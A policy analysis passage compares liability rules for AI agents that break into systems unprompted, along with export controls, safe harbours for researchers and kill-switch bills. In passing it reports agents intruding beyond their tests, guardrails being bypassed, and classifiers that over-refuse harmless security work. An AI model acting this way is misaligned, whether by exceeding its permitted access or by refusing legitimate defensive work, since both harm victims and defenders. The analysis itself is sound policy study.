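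S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, but that description better fits the 26 June letter, because Anthropic and Lutnick agree that the company no longer needed a licence after 30 June. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about which further partners could have Mythos 5. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

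Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

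In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. She predicts that other American developers will also tighten their safeguards to avoid similar treatment. An Anthropic model's refusal to help Hugging Face investigate July's attack is suggestive, but nothing public shows that the new classifier was responsible. The outage lasted 19 days, but the stricter screening continued after the control ended.

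### China's draft

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but would not need it to let foreigners use one through a website, app or programming interface. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

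The draft therefore settles in advance whether remote use is an export, a question the American letter left to lawyers. It also includes exceptions from the start, but they may prove narrow, and ChinaTalk reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies before the final list takes effect. Both give foreign researchers who depend on Chinese open-weight models some reason to worry.

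### Licences and damages

The objection to drawing lessons about liability from these cases is that a licence requirement blocks conduct beforehand, whereas liability allows it and makes people pay for any harm. The difference is large for work that harms nobody. A researcher who harmlessly reports a flaw to a foreign company would owe nothing under strict liability, but under the 2015 draft she might have waited weeks for a licence while the flaw stayed open. A reward for reporting the flaw can offset the risk of paying damages but does not shorten the wait for a licence.

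The objection explains less about HP and Anthropic. Canada's version of the controls had not kept HP out, and a different sponsor returned to Japan a year later. Anthropic cut off American customers it could legally have served. Both companies were trying to avoid penalties that a government would impose afterwards, and fear of damages works in the same way. They went further than the law required because they could not easily tell what it allowed.

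A developer that was strictly liable for intrusions by its customers' agents would have a similar problem, and might turn away security researchers as the polymer suppliers turned away implant makers. The pressure would usually be weaker than it was on Anthropic in June, because Anthropic faced possible criminal charges and could not treat disobedience as a business expense, while a developer can usually treat damages as one.

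Liability can also have a narrower trigger than export controls. The Wassenaar entry and the June directive both applied because of what software could do, and many useful programs can do the same things. Anthropic's comparison of nine models shows that this ability differs little between developers. A rule that applies only once an agent has entered someone's computer doesn't affect the many researchers whose agents never do. The AI Agent Accountability Act falls somewhere between the two, because a developer's liability would require an intrusion but would also depend on its agent's ability to hack. Some developers would probably block more harmless requests, as Anthropic did, to show that their safeguards were reasonable.

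Licensing has an advantage over damages when the possible harm is too large for anyone to pay for. The R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a crate with a serial number. A model that runs only on its developer's servers has such a chokepoint, and the June directive took effect within hours because Anthropic could switch off its models. The objection is much stronger for open-weight models, because a developer can't switch off copies that others have downloaded.

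Export controls govern who receives a model, so they do not address most of the intrusions that began this debate. The Australian breach happened on 18 June, while Fable 5 was offline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Vetting customers would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's own test.

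## Combining the rules and protecting defenders

Lawmakers could set different standards for criminal and civil liability. Criminal law could keep requiring intent, or accept recklessness, while civil law could make whoever ran the agent pay for the harm regardless of intent. Hugging Face could then recover its clean-up costs from OpenAI without proving what anyone at OpenAI knew. An engineer would risk prison only for intending the intrusion or, if the law accepted recklessness, for knowingly taking the risk that it would happen.

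The rule on straying livestock already works this way. A farmer whose cattle trample a neighbour's vegetables pays for the damage but is not charged with trespass. Hacking law links civil and criminal liability, because victims can sue under the CFAA only if someone has violated it. Congress would therefore have to create a separate civil claim and state that it covers clean-up costs and copied data, since judges often reject suits over purely financial loss.

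### The argument and its weak points

The case for two tracks has five steps:

1. A conviction condemns people and can imprison them, so it should require a guilty mind.
2. Damages do neither. They decide who bears a loss that has already happened.
3. When an agent breaks in unprompted, the loss stays with the victim unless the law moves it.
4. The people who run the agent chose the risk, gain from it and can do the most to reduce it.
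5. They should therefore pay without proof of fault, but face punishment only if they had a guilty mind.

Few people would imprison someone who lacked a guilty mind, though the Hawley-Murphy bill seems to make negligence enough for a crime. Damages do little to punish a company that can insure itself or raise its prices, but they may well punish an independent researcher. A $400,000 liability for one copied database would be almost 40 times Morris's fine, and a civil track that treated independent researchers like OpenAI would probably stop useful work.

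The claim about gain and control also fits some cases better than others. A laboratory benefits from its tests and designs the sandbox. The researcher gives away much of the benefit, and the ordinary customer has almost no say in how an agent pursues a harmless goal. Axios quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, as saying that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies hosting or deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

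A civil track could follow that division. A firm that runs agents as part of its business would pay for their intrusions, and the provider would pay when an ordinary customer's harmless request went wrong. Providers might then go back to blocking more harmless security requests, which would hurt defenders.

### When prosecutors never act

Prosecutors may rarely use the criminal track against companies, because knowledge in a large company is scattered among its staff, as it apparently was at OpenAI before the attack. If prosecutors never charge anyone, only strict civil liability remains of the two-track rule, and a rich company can treat damages as a running cost. Slabe objects that damages only move money between two parties. A conviction can also support an order to withdraw a model, or probation while the company builds a compliance programme under supervision.

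Accepting recklessness on the criminal track would help. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recommends another route for AI developers, taken from Australian law. Courts there can infer a corporation's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices, without identifying a guilty manager. The leading case, from 2024, was a civil one about a college that had removed protections for students from its enrolment process. The method needs care in criminal cases, because a badly organised company may not have noticed the danger, and treating its disorganisation as a state of mind could make negligence count as recklessness.

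Strict liability can also reduce what the public learns about an intrusion. In a negligence suit, the victim's lawyers demand internal messages to prove carelessness, and some of those messages become public at trial. Under strict liability, the messages are mostly irrelevant. A laboratory could pay quickly and ask for confidentiality, and others could then make the same mistake because they never learned what went wrong.

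Public investigations can fill part of that gap. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios, and California's suit may make some of them public. But *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the attack shows the need for better rules on sharing information. According to Slabe's summary of their analysis, arguably none of the new state AI laws required anyone to report the attack. A two-track rule therefore needs a reporting duty that applies even when the company has paid.

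### Other ways of mixing the standards

Krook's paper concerns agents that hire people through online job platforms to do parts of a crime, perhaps without telling them what the work is for. It considers five scenarios, with four possible culprits in each. In one, a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and it organises an illegal pyramid scheme. Of the 20 results, one is clear guilt, for a user who wanted the crime. Ten depend on what the person knew or how careless they were, and in the other nine the party has no legal responsibility.

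To close the gap, Krook would make users and hired helpers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and create intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI model's guardrails. Developers would face strict liability offences for systemic risks, meaning risks of harm to whole societies, economies or infrastructures. Krook also suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal pays for the harm it does. The user would be the agent's keeper, and liability would depend on whether they knew the agent was of a dangerous kind, such as one without safeguards. Krook concedes that this reintroduces foreseeability, since an agent may never have misbehaved before.

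Most of this mixture is criminal law, and it would fall hardest on the people least able to prevent intrusions. By December 2026 it is almost common knowledge that agents sometimes hack, so an ordinary customer with a harmless goal could commit a strict liability offence. The independent researcher may need to get around guardrails to do her job, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and Krook accepts that such an offence could burden people who bypass them for research. OpenAI switched off its own safeguards, but the attack on Hugging Face was probably too small to be a systemic risk. Krook's distinction would work better for dividing civil liability, where a provider could recover what it paid from a customer who knowingly bypassed the guardrails.

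An online essay, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, rejects separate civil and criminal tracks. In both kinds of case, it would treat whoever runs a model as having done what the model did, and would look for intent in the AI even if nobody at the company had any. OpenAI itself would count as having hacked Hugging Face. The essay clearly assigns responsibility, including to a company that runs its own model on rented hardware and to a private individual who runs an open-weight model at home. But that individual could also be guilty of criminal hacking because of what her agent decided overnight. A legislature could adopt the essay's rules on who is responsible for damages and leave out the rest.

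### A safe harbour for defensive agents

A few European countries already protect researchers who meet stated conditions. A safe harbour for researchers who use AI agents would have to base its conditions on what the researcher sets up and does. If she lost protection whenever her agent exceeded its instructions, the safe harbour would never cover an unintended intrusion.

| Condition | What it costs an independent researcher | What it gives a victim |
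|---|---|---|
| Written scope: a dated list of the systems, methods and data the agent may use | An hour or two, and some freedom to improvise | Proof of whether the researcher or the agent went too far |
| Containment: blocks on other addresses and on bulk copying | The largest expense, at $3,000 a run in the worked example | Fewer and smaller intrusions |
| Logs: a complete record of the agent's commands | Little storage, but a file of evidence against her | A list of the files the agent opened and the passwords to change |
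| A means of stopping the agent | Her time, since she cannot leave it running overnight unwatched | A shorter intrusion, and somebody to call |
| Prompt notice to anyone affected | An admission, and perhaps a lawyer's fee | Knowledge of the break-in, which some of Anthropic's victims lacked |

Written scope is easier for a hired tester to get, because the client can sign it. The Iowa courthouse case shows that the wrong body may sign, so the tester should also check who owns each machine. An independent researcher who tests a live website cannot cut her agent off from the internet, so she has to contain it with a filter that lets it reach only the listed addresses.

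A defender's logs may contain customer records that should never have left the victim's system, so she should have to encrypt the logs and delete those records once the victim has what it needs. She will also keep worse logs if she expects a prosecutor to read them, so a statute could forbid prosecutors from using the logs against anyone who met the other conditions.

People who comply should be fully protected from prosecution, under state hacking laws as well as the CFAA. Protection from damages is harder to justify, because the victim has done nothing wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed framework, argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, is what would attach consequences to a developer's other duties. Large laboratories could describe most of their hacking tests as defensive,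 with some justification, so a civil safe harbour open to everyone would leave little of the liability rule in place. The safe harbour should exclude companies above a certain size, which can afford to pay damages.

### Caps, insurance and a fund

A cap on damages for everyone would recreate the judgment-proof problem by statute and undo much of what strict liability achieves. A deployer that can never owe more than $100,000 has the same incentive as one with only $100,000 in assets, and in the worked example that deployer skips containment.

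Suppose instead that a $25,000 cap on damages applies only to people who meet the safe harbour's conditions. A contained run then costs a compliant researcher $3,000 for containment and $125 in expected damages (0.5% of $25,000), or $3,125 in all. The run is worth $3,500 to her, so she goes ahead. Under full strict liability, it would have cost her $5,000, and she would not have gone ahead.

The cap also makes reporting an intrusion cheaper than staying silent. If the victim has a 40% chance of tracing the intrusion, silence costs a researcher with $100,000 in assets $40,000 on average, while reporting costs her $25,000. The cap alone does not give her enough reason to buy containment, because an uncontained run still costs her only $2,000 on average. That incentive has to come from the threat of losing protection from prosecution.

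A compensation fund could cover the other $375,000, which somebody must still bear, at an average cost of $1,875 a run. Each run gives other users of the software $2,500 of benefit, which is more than that cost, so a levy on software makers and AI developers would charge roughly the right people. Congress did something similar for vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits had driven manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose pays for injuries, and patients do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

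Ordinary intrusions would not need a large fund. At $400,000 each, the six that Anthropic found would have cost $2.4 million. A flat levy would charge careful and careless developers the same amount, so the levy should rise with a developer's record of intrusions. But one attack on a power grid could empty the fund. The Price-Anderson Act handles that risk for nuclear accidents in layers. Each reactor's owner must carry insurance, all the owners contribute if an accident costs more than the policy covers, and their liability is capped.

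Compulsory insurance would give victims someone who can pay. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn that strict liability would impede the use of agents if deployers had no practical way to manage the exposure, such as insurance. They have an interest in this problem because they propose a legal registry for agents, but insurers' moves to exclude AI support their point. There are signs of a market. Yao notes that HSB, part of the insurer Munich Re, announced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. Whether such a policy would pay for an agent's break-in depends on its wording.

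A sensible mandate would begin with laboratories and commercial testing firms, which can buy insurance or set money aside. If it applied to individuals while insurers refused to sell to them, it would effectively ban independent research with agents. A university or bug bounty platform might instead buy one policy for all its researchers.

### Duties that apply before any harm

A company becomes liable only after its agent has harmed someone. Two bills would apply earlier. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. They would have to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. The department could then order a proportionate response, from restricting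 one account to a full shutdown.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which would help a victim who later sued. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It exempts anyone who runs or supplies a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, so independent researchers would have no duties under it, though a shutdown order could still take away a model they rely on.

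The bill would probably not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's had ceased to be, but it sets no such condition on "other structured testing". This gap may exist because the published text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. Making the exception unavailable for any test that affects an outsider would fix it.

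The reports would also do little to help victims directly. They go to the department, which could not release non-public information from them under freedom of information law. The bill's duty to notify applies only after a shutdown order and covers only the model's operators and users, so it would not cover a company whose database an agent had copied. It would be worth extending the safe harbour's rule on notifying anyone affected to laboratories, because their agents have done most of the damage so far.

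The Stop Rogue AI Act takes a gentler approach. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for organisations that have agents on their networks. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, these would cover keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access at any time. Axios reports that the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs and would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would press federal contractors to meet them.

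Verified identity would help least with intruders, because an agent that breaks in with stolen passwords will not identify itself. The logs and the power to revoke access are more useful. A safe harbour could adopt them by reference, so researchers would know in advance which logs were good enough. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security, so the drafters of any standard should make sure that someone working alone can meet it with free software.

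Neither bill is close to becoming law. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, although Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants it passed before the session ends in early January. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the Senate had no timetable for voting on its own AI bills. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and Trump threatened before the elections to become "Mr. Veto" if they did, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Giella also describes AI as one of the few policy areas with bipartisan support.

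### The four test cases under each rule

The table shows each rule as if it were the only one in force and the victim could trace the agent. The two-track rule includes the safe harbour, the conditional cap and the fund.

| Test case | Rule | Who pays for the harm | Likely effect on defensive research | Likely effect on caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Intent | The victim | Almost none | Weak, and dependent on reputation and self-protection |
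| | Negligence | The laboratory if careless, otherwise the victim | Small | Better containment, but no fewer tests |
| | Strict liability | The laboratory | Small, since expected harm per run is low | Strongest, but with a reason to hide intrusions |
| | Two-track | The laboratory, without a cap | Small | As under strict liability, with prosecution for ignoring a known danger |
| Hired tester | Intent | The outsider, unless the firm knew the target was not its client's | Almost none | Weak towards third parties |
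| | Negligence | The firm if it failed to check addresses, otherwise the outsider | Slightly dearer tests | Address checks become routine |
| | Strict liability | The firm, or the agent's developer under a product rule | Dearer tests, and trouble for small firms without insurance | Strong if the firm can pay |
| | Two-track | The firm up to the cap if it qualifies, then the fund | Modest price rise | Strong, because skipping containment forfeits the cap |
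| Independent researcher | Intent | The researcher, because she meant to get in | Fear already stops some projects | She avoids owners who might object, with little reward for containment |
| | Negligence | The researcher if careless, otherwise the victim | Moderate, until courts settle what counts as careful | Good if she knows the standard |
| | Strict liability | The researcher, as far as her assets go | The most harmful, since it stops some runs worth doing | Excessive in someone with a house to lose, weak in a shell company |
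| | Two-track | The researcher up to the cap, then the fund | Probably better than today if the statute is clear | Good, with a reason to report |
| Ordinary customer | Intent | The victim | None | Almost none |
| | Negligence | The provider if its safeguards were careless, otherwise usually the victim | Small | Providers improve their safeguards |
| | Strict liability | The provider or the customer, whichever the law names | Providers may refuse more security requests | Strong if the provider pays, mostly wasted on the customer |
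| | Two-track | The provider, unless the customer knowingly bypassed its guardrails | The same risk of refusals | Strong where the provider controls the agent |
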